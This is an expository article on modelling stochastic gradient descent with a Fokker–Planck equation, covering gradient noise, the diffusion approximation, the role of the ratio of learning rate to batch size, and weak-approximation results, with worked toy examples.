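# Does the Fokker–Planck equation describe how stochastic gradient noise moves neural network parameters?

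## What are gradient noise and a distribution of parameters?

The Fokker–Planck equation describes how the probability density of a quantity changes over time when the quantity moves partly at random. Adriaan Fokker and Max Planck introduced it in 1914 and 1917 for particles subject to both a steady force and random knocks, such as a grain suspended in water. Andrey Kolmogorov derived it independently in 1931, so it is also called the Kolmogorov forward equation.

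A neural network turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them to bring the outputs close to the desired ones. The usual training methods use only a small random sample of the data at each step, so the parameters wander a little as they improve, much like a small grain suspended in water. Researchers have therefore used the Fokker–Planck equation to describe where training is likely to take a network. To judge whether the equation applies, we need to know what is random in a training step and what the equation's probability density describes.

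### One step of training

The straight line $\hat y = wx + c$ is a model with only two parameters, $\theta = (w, c)$, far fewer than any real network has. We fit it to three examples, $(x, y) = (0,1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(2,4)$. The *loss* measures how badly the line fits. For one example it is half the squared error, $\ell = \tfrac12(\hat y - y)^2$, and the average loss $L(\theta)$ is the mean over all three. The *gradient* $\nabla L$ lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases, so a small move against the gradient lowers the loss.

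At $w = c = 0$, the three examples have gradients $(0,-1)$, $(-1,-1)$ and $(-8,-4)$, with mean $(-3,-2)$. Gradient descent multiplies the mean by a small *learning rate* $\eta$ and subtracts the result from the parameters. With $\eta = 0.1$, the parameters move to $(0.3, 0.2)$.

*Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) does the same with a random *batch* of $B$ examples in place of the whole dataset, because the full average is too expensive to compute at every step when there are millions of examples:

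$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\, g_k, \qquad g_k = \frac1B \sum_{i \in \text{batch}} \nabla \ell_i(\theta_k).$$

With $B = 1$, the first SGD step lands on $(0, 0.1)$, $(0.1, 0.1)$ or $(0.8, 0.4)$, each with probability one third. The mean of these points is $(0.3, 0.2)$, which is where gradient descent lands, but none of the three possible SGD steps lands there.

### Gradient noise and its covariance

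*Gradient noise* is the error in the batch gradient: $\xi_k = g_k - \nabla L(\theta_k)$. In the example it takes the values $(3,1)$, $(2,1)$ and $(-5,-2)$, which add up to zero. The *noise covariance* $\Sigma$ collects the variance of each component and the covariance of each pair. Here, for batches of one,

$$\Sigma_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 12.7 & 5 \\ 5 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two components are almost perfectly correlated, so nearly all of the noise lies along one direction in the $(w,c)$ plane. Noise whose variance depends on direction is called *anisotropic*. The noise also changes with the parameters. At the best-fitting line, $w = 1.5$ and $c = 0.5$, the variance of the slope component has dropped from 12.7 to 0.67. Some noise remains because no straight line passes through all three points, so the examples still give different gradients. SGD with a fixed learning rate therefore keeps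 fluctuating around the minimum.

Larger batches quieten the noise. Suppose the batch consists of $B$ independent draws with individual errors $\xi^{(1)}, \dots, \xi^{(B)}$, each with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma_1$. Then

$$\Sigma = \mathbb E\!\left[\Big(\tfrac1B\sum_i \xi^{(i)}\Big)\Big(\tfrac1B\sum_j \xi^{(j)}\Big)^{\!\top}\right] = \frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{i,j}\mathbb E\big[\xi^{(i)}\xi^{(j)\top}\big] = \frac{\Sigma_1}{B}.$$

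The double sum has $B^2$ terms, but independence makes every term with $i \neq j$ average to zero, leaving only $B$ terms. The standard deviation of the noise, its typical size, therefore falls as $1/\sqrt B$, so quadrupling the batch halves it. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) states the rule in this $1/\sqrt B$ form.

This argument doesn't require the noise to be Gaussian, as Zantedeschi and Muthuraman (2026) point out in *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They also stress that batch size changes the scale of the noise but not its shape, because the data and the loss determine which directions are noisy.

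The draws are not independent, though, if a batch takes $B$ different examples from a fixed set of $N$. The covariance then becomes $\frac{\Sigma_1}{B}\cdot\frac{N-B}{N-1}$, an equivalent form of the correction that Zantedeschi and Muthuraman give. In the toy problem, this halves the variance compared with independent draws when $B = 2$, and the noise disappears when $B = 3$ because the batch is the whole dataset. The correction is tiny in realistic settings. Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, used batches of 50 from a set of 50,000 images, which makes the factor about 0.999.

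### Curvature

How far the noise can push the parameters depends on how steeply the loss rises around them. Take a single parameter and the loss $L = \tfrac12 h\theta^2$. Its gradient is $h\theta$, and its second derivative, the curvature, is $h$. Without noise, one step gives

$$\theta_{k+1} = (1 - \eta h)\,\theta_k.$$

When $\eta h$ is small, the parameter moves slowly toward zero. When $\eta h$ is between 1 and 2, each step overshoots the minimum but lands closer to it than before. When $\eta h$ exceeds 2, meaning the curvature $h$ exceeds $2/\eta$, each step lands farther from the minimum than the last, and the parameter diverges.

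With many parameters, the curvature differs by direction, and a matrix of second derivatives, the *Hessian*, replaces $h$. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along its eigenvectors, which are directions in parameter space. The largest eigenvalue is the *sharpness*. In the straight-line example, the Hessian has eigenvalues of about 2.39 and 0.28, so the loss surface is a long valley, steep across and gentle along its length. Gradient descent on this surface diverges for any learning rate above $2/2.39 \approx 0.84$.

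### Brownian motion, drift and diffusion

SGD moves in jumps, whereas the Fokker–Planck equation belongs to motion in continuous time. The bridge between them is *Brownian motion*, also called the Wiener process: a random path $W_t$ that starts at zero, never jumps, and makes moves that are independent of its past. Over any stretch of time of length $s$ the move has a Gaussian distribution with variance $s$:

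$$W_{t+s} - W_t \sim \mathcal N(0, s).$$

The variance of a Brownian particle's position grows in proportion to time, so its typical distance from the starting point grows as the square root of time. The particle takes four times as long to get twice as far.

A *stochastic differential equation* (SDE) adds Brownian motion to an ordinary law of motion:

$$d\theta = a(\theta)\,dt + b(\theta)\,dW_t.$$

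In a short time $dt$, the state moves by $a\,dt$, the *drift*, and receives a random Gaussian kick with standard deviation $b\sqrt{dt}$, the *diffusion*. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) contrasts an SDE, whose starting point determines only the probabilities of later positions, with an ordinary differential equation, whose starting point determines the whole future path. The SDE's probabilities form a function of position and time, and a partial differential equation describes how that function changes.

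For SGD the natural choice of drift is the downhill direction, and the natural choice of diffusion is one that reproduces the gradient noise. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, like many others, write

$$d\theta = -\nabla L(\theta)\,dt + \sqrt{\eta\,\Sigma(\theta)}\;dW_t,$$

where one training step takes up an amount $\eta$ of time. Over that time the drift moves the parameters by $-\eta\nabla L$ and the random part contributes covariance $\eta\Sigma \cdot \eta = \eta^2\Sigma$, the same mean and covariance as one step of SGD. This replacement of jumps by a continuous random path is the *diffusion approximation*.

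In the toy problem, one real step with $B=1$ leaves the slope $w$ at 0, 0.1 or 0.8. A Gaussian with the same mean (0.3) and standard deviation (0.36) gives about one run in five a negative slope, which is impossible after the real step. Over many steps, or with larger batches, sums of random errors tend toward a Gaussian, so the mismatch may shrink. Proofs and measurements are needed to determine how much it shrinks in a real network.

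### One run is a point, many runs are a cloud

At any moment, a training run has one value for each parameter, so it is a single point in a space with as many dimensions as the network has parameters. A probability density over that space describes where the run might have been if the random batches had been different.

Suppose many training runs start from the same parameters and differ only in their batches. This collection of runs is called an *ensemble*. In the toy problem, a third of the runs are at each of three points after one step. The runs occupy up to nine points after two steps, and up to $3^k$ after $k$ steps. At a coarse scale, these points look like a continuous cloud with density $p(\theta, t)$, whose integral over any region is the fraction of runs in that region at time $t$. The Fokker–Planck equation for SGD describes how this cloud drifts and spreads.

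Kühn and Rosenow define the covariance of the weights as an average over one infinitely long run instead of over many runs at the same step. The two averages agree if the distribution has stopped changing and a single run spends time in each region in proportion to its probability. Neither condition is guaranteed. In their own experiment, the weights kept drifting after the loss seemed to have settled, and they had to subtract the average drift to get meaningful variances.

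### Why nobody computes the density itself

Storing a density on a grid with ten points per parameter takes 100 cells for the straight line, which has two parameters. Kühn and Rosenow's small image classifier has about 137,000 parameters, so its grid would need about $10^{137{,}000}$ cells.

The covariance matrix of the parameters would be enough if the cloud were Gaussian, but for 137,000 parameters it has nearly 19 billion entries, and Kühn and Rosenow judged it impractical because of memory. For a language model with 410 million parameters, small by current standards, the matrix has about $1.7 \times 10^{17}$ entries and takes up roughly 670 petabytes at four bytes each. The matrix is also hard to estimate. An ensemble of $n$ runs spreads out in at most $n-1$ directions around its mean, so a few hundred runs leave almost the whole matrix undetermined.

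Researchers therefore measure projections of the distribution onto individual directions. Kühn and Rosenow recorded the position of the weights along the 5,000 Hessian eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues for 20,000 steps. This gives one number per step for each direction, and the variance of those numbers is easy to compute.

Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, used true ensembles of training runs. Their smallest network has only eight parameters, so they could track the full covariance matrix with 800 runs from one starting point. For a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, they copied a partly trained model 256 times, trained the copies on different batches for 200 steps, and compared only the total variance, summed over all parameters. Because 256 runs were too few to measure the distribution's higher moments, they examined the spread of the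 loss across runs instead.

The loss is the easiest summary of the parameters to compute. Another is the *weight norm*, the length of the parameter vector, which can be surprisingly sensitive to noise. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) reports that in small networks whose output stays the same when one rescales the weights, the norm grows steadily under SGD but stays constant under gradient descent on the full data.

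Ensembles of language models exist too, but they are small. For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and compared accuracy, loss and statistics of the weights such as the norm. The runs differ in their random initial parameters as well as their batches, so gradient noise is only one of two causes of the spread between them. Most runs behaved much alike, but at the largest size two of the ten had sudden spikes in the loss and ended with clearly worse accuracy. Ten runs are too few to estimate how often that happens, and a mean and variance would describe such a group poorly.

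Very different distributions of parameters can have the same average loss, norm and variance along a few thousand directions. Predicting the loss curve correctly is therefore a much easier test for a theory than predicting the density correctly.

### Two other equations with nearly the same name

Another line of research also writes down an equation for a density of parameters, and it is about something else. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, study a network that averages the outputs of $N$ units, or neurons:

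$$\hat y(x) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \sigma_*(x;\theta_i).$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the short list of parameters belonging to neuron $i$. One can plot all $N$ neurons of a single network as points in a space with only as many dimensions as one neuron has parameters. Mei and colleagues liken them to the particles of a gas. When $N$ is very large and the learning rate very small, the density $\rho_t$ of this gas obeys

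$$\partial_t \rho_t = 2\xi(t)\,\nabla\!\cdot\!\big(\rho_t\,\nabla\Psi(\theta;\rho_t)\big),$$

where $\xi(t)$ sets the learning-rate schedule and $\Psi$ acts as a landscape on which each neuron rolls downhill. The landscape depends on $\rho_t$ itself, since what one neuron should learn depends on what the others already do. This is the *mean-field* equation. In a test with 800 neurons, histograms of the trained weights closely matched its numerical solution.

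Training a thousand-neuron network once gives a thousand points in the mean-field distribution but only one in the ensemble distribution. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2022), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Artificial Neural Networks*, also treat neurons as interacting particles, and show that random fluctuations around the limiting density shrink as one over the square root of the width. In the infinite-width limit, the density therefore evolves deterministically, and batch noise has no effect on it. Mei and colleagues do get a diffusion term, and with it an equation of Fokker–Planck type, when they add artificial Gaussian noise to every update. This added noise is separate from the noise caused by the choice of batch.

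*Diffusion models*, the systems behind many image generators, also use the Fokker–Planck equation. They add noise to pictures step by step until nothing recognizable remains, and a neural network learns to reverse the process. *Rethinking the Diffusion Model from a Langevin Perspective* (2026) writes the noising stage as the SDE $dx = f(x,t)\,dt + g(t)\,dW$ and derives its Fokker–Planck equation. Here $x$ is a picture, so the density is over pictures. The designer chooses $f$ and $g$, so the equation is exact by construction. With SGD, the noise comes from the data, its covariance changes as the parameters move, and the SDE only approximates a process that moves in jumps.

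## How does the Fokker–Planck equation follow from the training update?

Each step of SGD moves every run in an ensemble, and an exact rule gives the resulting change in the density of runs. To get the Fokker–Planck equation, we expand this rule in powers of the learning rate, keep two terms, and replace the step count with continuous time. The derivation needs six assumptions, which we number as they come up.

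### The exact rule for one step

Let $p_k(\theta)$ be the density of runs after $k$ steps. A run at $\theta'$ whose batch has gradient $g(\theta')$ moves to $\theta' - \eta g(\theta')$. To find the density at $\theta$ after the step, we add up the runs from every place $\theta'$ that some batch connects to $\theta$, weighting each by the probability of that batch:

$$p_{k+1}(\theta) = \int p_k(\theta')\;\mathbb E_{\text{batch}}\Big[\delta\big(\theta - \theta' + \eta\, g(\theta')\big)\Big]\,d\theta'.$$

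This is the *master equation*. Here $\delta$ is the Dirac delta, a spike of zero width and total weight one. In the straight-line example, the equation turns the single spike at the starting point into three spikes, each with weight one third, one for each possible batch.

The equation assumes that the batch probabilities are the same for every run at $\theta'$, whatever its history. This is assumption 1, *independent batches*, and it holds if each step draws its batch afresh from the whole dataset. Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* that sampling without replacement violates it. If training goes through a shuffled dataset once per epoch, the batches a run has already used limit which batches can come next, so $p_k$ alone no longer determines $p_{k+1}$.

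### Expanding in powers of the learning rate

Take any smooth function $f(\theta)$, such as one coordinate of $\theta$. After a step from $\theta$ its value is

$$f(\theta - \eta g) = f - \eta\sum_i g_i\,\partial_i f + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_{i,j} g_i g_j\,\partial_i\partial_j f - \cdots$$

Averaging over batches replaces $g_i$ with $\partial_i L$ and $g_ig_j$ with its mean, the *second moment* $M_{ij} = \mathbb E[g_i g_j]$. Averaging over the ensemble then multiplies everything by $p_k$ and integrates. Integration by parts moves the derivatives from $f$ to $p_k$, and each one brings a minus sign that cancels a minus sign above. Because the result holds for every $f$, the densities themselves must satisfy

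$$p_{k+1} - p_k = \eta \sum_i \partial_i\big(p_k\,\partial_i L\big) + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_{i,j}\partial_i\partial_j\big(M_{ij}\,p_k\big) + \frac{\eta^3}{6}\sum_{i,j,l}\partial_i\partial_j\partial_l\big(\mathbb E[g_ig_jg_l]\,p_k\big) + \cdots$$

This is the *Kramers–Moyal expansion*. Leen and Moody derived this discrete-time version for neural networks in *Weight Space Probability Densities in Stochastic Learning* (1992). With all its terms, the expansion is as exact as the master equation.

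Assumption 2, *smooth loss*, is that the loss has enough derivatives for the expansion. Networks built from ReLU units, whose output has a kink at zero, don't strictly satisfy it. Assumption 3, *finite moments*, is that the averages of products of gradients are finite. This is always true for a finite dataset with finite gradients, but a few examples with extreme gradients can make the averages too large for the expansion to be useful.

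### Keeping two terms

Assumption 4, *negligible higher moments*, lets us drop every term after the second. The third term is smaller than the second by a factor of roughly the length of one step divided by the distance over which the density changes. The approximation is therefore poor just after training starts, when the density is concentrated at a few points, and improves as the runs spread over a region much wider than a single step.

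It is tempting to say that the third term must be small because it carries $\eta^3$. In 1994 Heskes, in *On Fokker-Planck approximations of on-line learning processes*, showed why this is wrong: the density depends on $\eta$ too. Take one parameter with $L = \tfrac12 h\theta^2$ and noise of constant variance $s^2$. The two-term equation has a stationary density close to $\exp(-h\theta^2/\eta s^2)$, which gets steeper as $\eta$ shrinks. At a fixed distance from the minimum, every derivative contributes a factor of $1/\eta$ and cancels one power of the learning rate. The ratio of the third term to the second comes to about

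$$\frac23 \times \text{skewness of the noise} \times \frac{h\theta}{s},$$

and $\eta$ has dropped out. Close to the minimum, the mean gradient $h\theta$ is small compared with the noise $s$, so truncation works. In the tails it fails unless the noise is nearly Gaussian, and a smaller learning rate doesn't help. Heskes concluded that the approximation is strictly valid only near a minimum or, elsewhere, for a number of steps on the order of $1/\eta$.

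### From steps to continuous time

Now we set $t = k\eta$, as in the diffusion approximation. This uses assumption 5, a *constant learning rate*, which is the easiest assumption to relax. If a schedule multiplies the learning rate by a factor $u(t)$, both the drift and the random term in the SDE are multiplied by $u(t)$.

Assumption 6, *small steps*, says that the gradient and its noise barely change over the length of one step. For a direction of curvature $h$ this means that $\eta h$ is much less than 1. We can then expand the left-hand side in time:

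$$p(\theta, t+\eta) - p(\theta,t) = \eta\,\partial_t p + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\partial_t^2 p + \cdots$$

Dropping the second time derivative and keeping $M$ on the right gives the wrong equation. The second moment contains the squared mean as well as the noise, $M_{ij} = \Sigma_{ij} + \partial_iL\,\partial_jL$, so it isn't zero even when there is no noise. In the straight-line example, full-data gradient descent moves the slope from 0 to exactly 0.3 in every run, but an equation with $M$ in its diffusion term would give the slope a standard deviation of 0.3 after that step.

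The second time derivative removes the error. To leading order $\partial_t p = \nabla\!\cdot(p\nabla L)$. Applying this twice gives

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\,\partial_t^2 p = \frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{i,j}\partial_i\partial_j\big(\partial_iL\,\partial_jL\;p\big) - \frac{\eta}{4}\nabla\!\cdot\!\big(p\,\nabla|\nabla L|^2\big).$$

The first part cancels the squared mean inside $M$ and leaves the covariance $\Sigma$. The second part adds $\tfrac{\eta}{4}|\nabla L|^2$ to the loss in the drift. Li, Tai and E (2017), in *Stochastic modified equations and adaptive stochastic gradient algorithms*, have the same extra term in the more accurate of their two SDEs. It changes the drift along a direction of curvature $h$ by a fraction $\eta h/2$, and it vanishes at a minimum, where the noise generally does not. The standard theory leaves it out, and we arrive at

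$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial t} = \nabla\!\cdot\!\big(p\,\nabla L\big) + \frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{i,j}\partial_i\partial_j\big(\Sigma_{ij}\,p\big).$$

This is the Fokker–Planck equation for SGD. It governs the density of the SDE

$$dX = -\nabla L(X)\,dt + \big(\eta\,\Sigma(X)\big)^{1/2}\,dW,$$

the same one that came from matching the mean and covariance of a single step.

Splitting a training step into small slices shows why the covariance is the right quantity. If one step with mean $m$ and variance $v$ is cut into $K$ independent slices, each slice has mean $m/K$ and variance $v/K$, so its second moment is $v/K + m^2/K^2$. The second moments of all $K$ slices add up to $v + m^2/K$, which approaches $v$ as $K$ grows. *Shift-Curvature, SGD, and Generalization* (Bradley, Gomez-Uribe and Vuyyuru, 2021) turns this argument into a full derivation.

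Researchers have disagreed for over thirty years about whether the diffusion term should use the second moment or the covariance of the update. In the early 1990s, Günter Radons and colleagues used the second moment, while Lars Hansen and colleagues used the covariance. Heskes found that the covariance fits steps taken at regular intervals and the second moment fits steps taken at random times. When the timing is random, some runs will have taken more steps than others, so runs spread out even if the gradient has no noise.

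Ignashin and colleagues argued in 2026 that the standard equation omits a squared-gradient term as large as the diffusion term it keeps. They compare $p_{k+1}-p_k$ with $\partial_t p$ and leave out the second time derivative, so they overstate the error while the parameter distribution is still changing. Once the distribution is stationary, all the time derivatives are zero and nothing cancels the squared-gradient term, so they are right that the second moment belongs in the equation. Near a minimum, the difference is again a correction of relative size $\eta h$.

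### What each term does

The term $\nabla\!\cdot(p\nabla L)$ moves probability downhill on the loss while conserving the total. On its own, it would concentrate the density at the minima.

The other term spreads the density out. If $\Sigma$ is constant, it acts like the equation for heat in a metal bar, lowering peaks and filling hollows, and it acts most strongly in the noisiest directions. When $\Sigma$ depends on the parameters, it has to stay inside both derivatives, because SGD computes the gradient before it moves, so the size of each random kick depends on where the step starts. Mathematicians call this the *Itô* convention. In one dimension the term splits into two parts:

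$$\frac{\eta}{2}\,(\Sigma p)'' = \frac{\eta}{2}\,(\Sigma p')' + \frac{\eta}{2}\,(\Sigma' p)'.$$

The second part has the form of a drift with velocity $-\tfrac{\eta}{2}\Sigma'$, toward places with less noise. A run's average step is still $-\eta\nabla L$; the drift arises because runs leave noisy places faster than less noisy ones. On a perfectly flat loss, the density would settle so that $\Sigma p$ is constant. In the straight-line example, the variance of the slope's gradient is 19 times larger at the starting point than at the best fit. For a single parameter on a flat loss with those two noise levels, the density would end up 19 times higher at the less noisy point.

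In a large network, the noise also has no component in most directions. Barbieri, Bonforte and Ibarrondo (2025) note in *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* that the noise vectors of $N$ examples sum to zero, so $\Sigma$ has rank at most $N-1$. A network with 137,000 parameters and 50,000 training images therefore has at least 87,000 directions with no noise at any given point. The density then need not be a smooth function, so they have to work with more general probability measures.

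### Why the diffusion vanishes as the learning rate shrinks

The factor $\eta$ in the diffusion term often puzzles newcomers who know about Brownian motion. A grain in water spreads just as much per second when we describe its motion with shorter time steps, because the water determines how hard the grain is knocked.

In SGD the learning rate multiplies the whole batch gradient, so the drift and the noise in one step both scale with $\eta$. Training for time $T$ takes $T/\eta$ steps, and each adds variance $\eta^2\Sigma$, for a total of $\eta T\Sigma$. For $T=1$, ten steps at $\eta = 0.1$ add $0.1\,\Sigma$, while a hundred steps at $\eta = 0.01$ add $0.01\,\Sigma$. As $\eta\to0$ the noise vanishes, leaving *gradient flow*, $d\theta/dt = -\nabla L$.

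To make SGD resemble Brownian motion, Li and colleagues write the noise in each update as $\sqrt\eta\,V_k$, where $V_k$ has covariance $\eta\Sigma$. One factor of $\sqrt\eta$ corresponds to $\sqrt{dt}$, and the other stays in the diffusion coefficient, so each learning rate gives a different SDE.

Their simplest example shows how the match depends on the learning rate $\eta$. Two training examples have losses $(x-1)^2-1$ and $(x+1)^2-1$, so the average loss is $x^2$ and the gradient noise is always $+2$ or $-2$. The Fokker–Planck equation gives a Gaussian with mean $x_0e^{-2t}$ and variance $\eta(1-e^{-4t})$, which approaches $\eta$ in the long run. The update is $x \to (1-2\eta)x \pm 2\eta$, and its long-run variance is exactly $\eta/(1-\eta)$. At $\eta = 0.005$, the two long-run variances differ by half a percent. Li and colleagues averaged 5,000 runs at this learning rate and found good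 agreement with their more accurate SDE. At $\eta = 0.5$, every step lands on $+1$ or $-1$ no matter where it began, so the true long-run variance is 1, while the equation gives 0.5.

### Why only the ratio of learning rate to batch size matters

With independent draws $\Sigma = \Sigma_1/B$, and the diffusion term becomes

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i,j}\partial_i\partial_j\big(\Sigma_{1,ij}\,p\big).$$

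The learning rate and the batch size appear in the equation only as the ratio $\eta/B$, which Bradley and colleagues call the temperature. Training with $\eta = 0.1$ and $B = 50$ should therefore give the same density at time $t$ as training with $\eta = 0.4$ and $B = 200$, though the second run reaches $t$ in a quarter of the steps.

Their expansion also shows that the rule should fail first at large learning rates, where two runs with the same ratio $\eta/B$ should begin to differ. In the continuous-time version, the neglected term of order $m$ is proportional to $(\eta/B)^{m-1}$, so even the non-Gaussian part of the noise depends on $\eta$ and $B$ only through their ratio. The errors from taking finite steps, such as the extra drift from $\tfrac{\eta}{4}|\nabla L|^2$, depend on $\eta$ alone. Bradley and colleagues cite Priya Goyal and colleagues (2017) for this failure. *Towards Theoretical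 Understanding of Large Batch Training in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) reports that the rule does well within its range. Four-layer networks trained on handwritten digits with the same ratio ended with very similar curvature and nearly the same training and test error.

### Who derived it

Helge Ritter and Klaus Schulten derived a Fokker–Planck equation in 1988 for a self-organising map, a network that learns without target outputs. Radons and colleagues did the same in 1990 for networks trained with backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients. In 1991 Heskes and Kappen covered learning rules in general in *Learning processes in neural networks*. They wanted networks that keep adapting to a changing environment, which requires a learning rate that never falls to zero. They therefore needed to know how large the resulting fluctuations are. By letting the learning steps happen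 at random times, they derived a continuous-time master equation without approximation.

Leen and Moody kept the steps regular and stressed that the diffusion matrix changes with position. They also found that the whole Kramers–Moyal series can be summed for a rule that, at each step, picks one weight at random and moves it by a fixed amount against the sign of its gradient. The weights then stay on a grid, and the exact sum looks like the Fokker–Planck equation with its derivatives replaced by differences between neighbouring grid points. In the companion paper *Weight Space Probability Densities in Stochastic Learning* (1992), Orr and Leen used the theory to predict how long noise takes to move the weights from one minimum to another.

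Deep learning revived interest in the subject. In a paper whose first version dates from 2015, Li and colleagues proved that averages over the SDE stay close to averages over SGD for a fixed length of training time, without requiring Gaussian gradient noise. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, made stronger assumptions (Gaussian noise, a constant $\Sigma$ and a quadratic loss) and derived an SDE with an explicit Gaussian stationary distribution. They wanted to use SGD to sample from a probability distribution, so they needed only the region around one minimum, and they warned that their assumptions often fail early in training. Stanisław Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) used a similar approximation, with noise of the same strength in every direction, to argue that $\eta/B$ controls how strongly SGD favours wide minima over deep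 ones.

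## What has been proved about how closely the diffusion follows SGD?

The randomness in SGD comes from the choice of batches and is unrelated to the Brownian motion that drives the SDE. No single SGD path therefore corresponds to a particular SDE path, and only the distributions over many runs can agree.

To compare distributions, mathematicians pick a *test function* $g(\theta)$, such as the loss, one coordinate or the squared weight norm, and compare its average under the two processes. The SDE is a *weak approximation of order $\alpha$* over a training time $T$ if every test function has a constant $C$, the same for all learning rates, such that

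$$\max_{k\le T/\eta}\big|\,\mathbb E\,g(\theta_k) - \mathbb E\,g(X_{k\eta})\,\big| \le C\,\eta^{\alpha}.$$

The test functions must be smooth, and they and their derivatives must grow no faster than a polynomial. These include all polynomials, so the means, covariances and all higher moments have to match.

The average of $g$ under the SDE is $\int g\,p\,d\theta$, where $p$ solves the Fokker–Planck equation. Weak approximation therefore bounds the error in integrals of the density, not in its value at each point. The runs in the straight-line example never have a smooth density, but their averages can still be close to averages over a smooth density. Li, Malladi and Arora point out in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)* that training and test error, the quantities practitioners care about most, aren't smooth enough to qualify as test functions.

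### The theorem of Li, Tai and E

Li, Tai and E proved the first version in 2017 and relaxed its conditions in a longer 2018 paper, *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I*. The 2018 proof assumes that the batches are independent and that the gradient on each batch is *Lipschitz*, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance the parameters move. It also assumes that the average loss has a continuous gradient and that its first three derivatives grow no faster than a polynomial, but the loss need not be convex. Under these conditions, the standard SDE is a weak approximation of order 1. If the average loss is somewhat smoother, adding $\tfrac{\eta}{4}|\nabla L|^2$ to the loss in the drift raises the order to 2.

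The two-example problem from the last section, with losses $(x-1)^2-1$ and $(x+1)^2-1$, shows what the orders mean. Starting from $x=1$, the mean SGD iterate at time $t=0.5$ is $(1-2\eta)^{0.5/\eta}$. The standard SDE gives a mean of $e^{-1}$, and the more accurate one gives $e^{-(1+\eta)}$.

| Learning rate | Mean of SGD | Error of the order-1 SDE | Error of the order-2 SDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.3487 | 0.0192 | 0.0013 |
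| 0.025 | 0.3585 | 0.0094 | 0.0003 |

Halving the learning rate halves the first error and quarters the second.

The Lipschitz condition is the hardest to meet. A network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn, $\hat y = w_1w_2x$, has a squared-error gradient that grows like the cube of the weights, so no single Lipschitz constant holds for all weights. Li and colleagues reply that if the runs never leave some bounded region, one can change the loss outside it without affecting any run. This argument works for smooth networks but not for ReLU networks, whose gradients jump at points the runs visit.

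### Swapping one step at a time

The proof first compares a single step of the two processes from the same point. An SGD step has mean $-\eta\nabla L$ and second moment $\eta^2(\Sigma + \nabla L\nabla L^\top)$. The standard SDE, run for time $\eta$, has the same second moment up to terms of size $\eta^3$, but its mean is

$$-\eta\nabla L + \frac{\eta^2}{4}\nabla|\nabla L|^2 + O(\eta^3).$$

The middle term appears because the SDE's drift changes during the step, while SGD uses the gradient from the start of the step. The extra drift in the order-2 SDE cancels this term. The third moments are of size $\eta^3$ for both processes, so the skewness of the noise doesn't matter at either order.

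The second part of the proof adds up the one-step errors. A hybrid run follows SGD for the first $j$ steps and the SDE for the rest, so it is pure SDE when $j=0$ and pure SGD when $j=T/\eta$. Moving from $j$ to $j+1$ replaces one step of the SDE with a step of SGD. Let $u(\theta,s)$ be the average final value of $g$ for an SDE run that is at $\theta$ at time $s$. The replacement changes the average final value of $g$ by the difference between the average of $u$ after an SGD step and its average after an SDE step. A Taylor expansion of $u$ turns this into a difference between the moments of the two steps, which is at most a constant times $\eta^{\alpha+1}$. There are $T/\eta$ replacements, so the total error is at most a constant times $\eta^\alpha$.

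This is compatible with Heskes's finding that the two-term expansion fails in the tails however small the learning rate is. At a fixed distance from the minimum, the density is exponentially small in $1/\eta$, so the tails contribute less to the average of a fixed test function than any power of $\eta$. A theory of rare events, such as jumps from one minimum to another, depends on those tails, and weak approximation gives little information about them.

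### How large the constant can be

The constant $C$ depends on the test function, the training time, the number of parameters and the Lipschitz constants, and Li, Tai and E don't estimate it closely. $C$ grows with training time because of the derivatives of $u$, which measure how much a small displacement during training changes the final result.

Small displacements grow near the top of a hill in the loss. On the loss $-\tfrac12\theta^2$, the gradient flow from $\theta = 1$ reaches $e^T$ at time $T$, while gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ falls short of that by about $\tfrac12\eta T e^T$. Keeping this error below 0.01 at $T=10$ takes a learning rate below $10^{-7}$, although $T=10$ is only 100 steps at $\eta = 0.1$. This is a worst case, because real losses don't decrease forever. Li, Malladi and Arora conclude that in the worst case the learning rate must be exponentially small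 in $T$. The theorem gives no numerical bound for any particular learning rate, so they devised a simulation method, SVAG, to test directly how well the diffusion matches SGD.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *On the diffusion approximation of nonconvex stochastic gradient descent*, also proved order 2 accuracy on a fixed time interval without assuming convexity. They averaged the master equation over a test function and bounded the error added at each step. They assumed that each example's loss has bounded derivatives up to the seventh, which excludes even a quadratic loss. They also used the SDE to predict that SGD escapes a saddle point in roughly $\eta^{-1}\log(1/\eta)$ steps, but noted that this isn't a proof for SGD, because their theorem covers a fixed time interval, while the escape time grows as $\eta$ shrinks.

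### Training for an unlimited time

If the loss is *strongly convex*, meaning that its curvature is everywhere above some positive number, small displacements shrink over time. The derivatives of $u$ then decay exponentially, so errors made long ago barely affect the final average. The one-step errors form a convergent series, and the error bound can use the same constant for all times.

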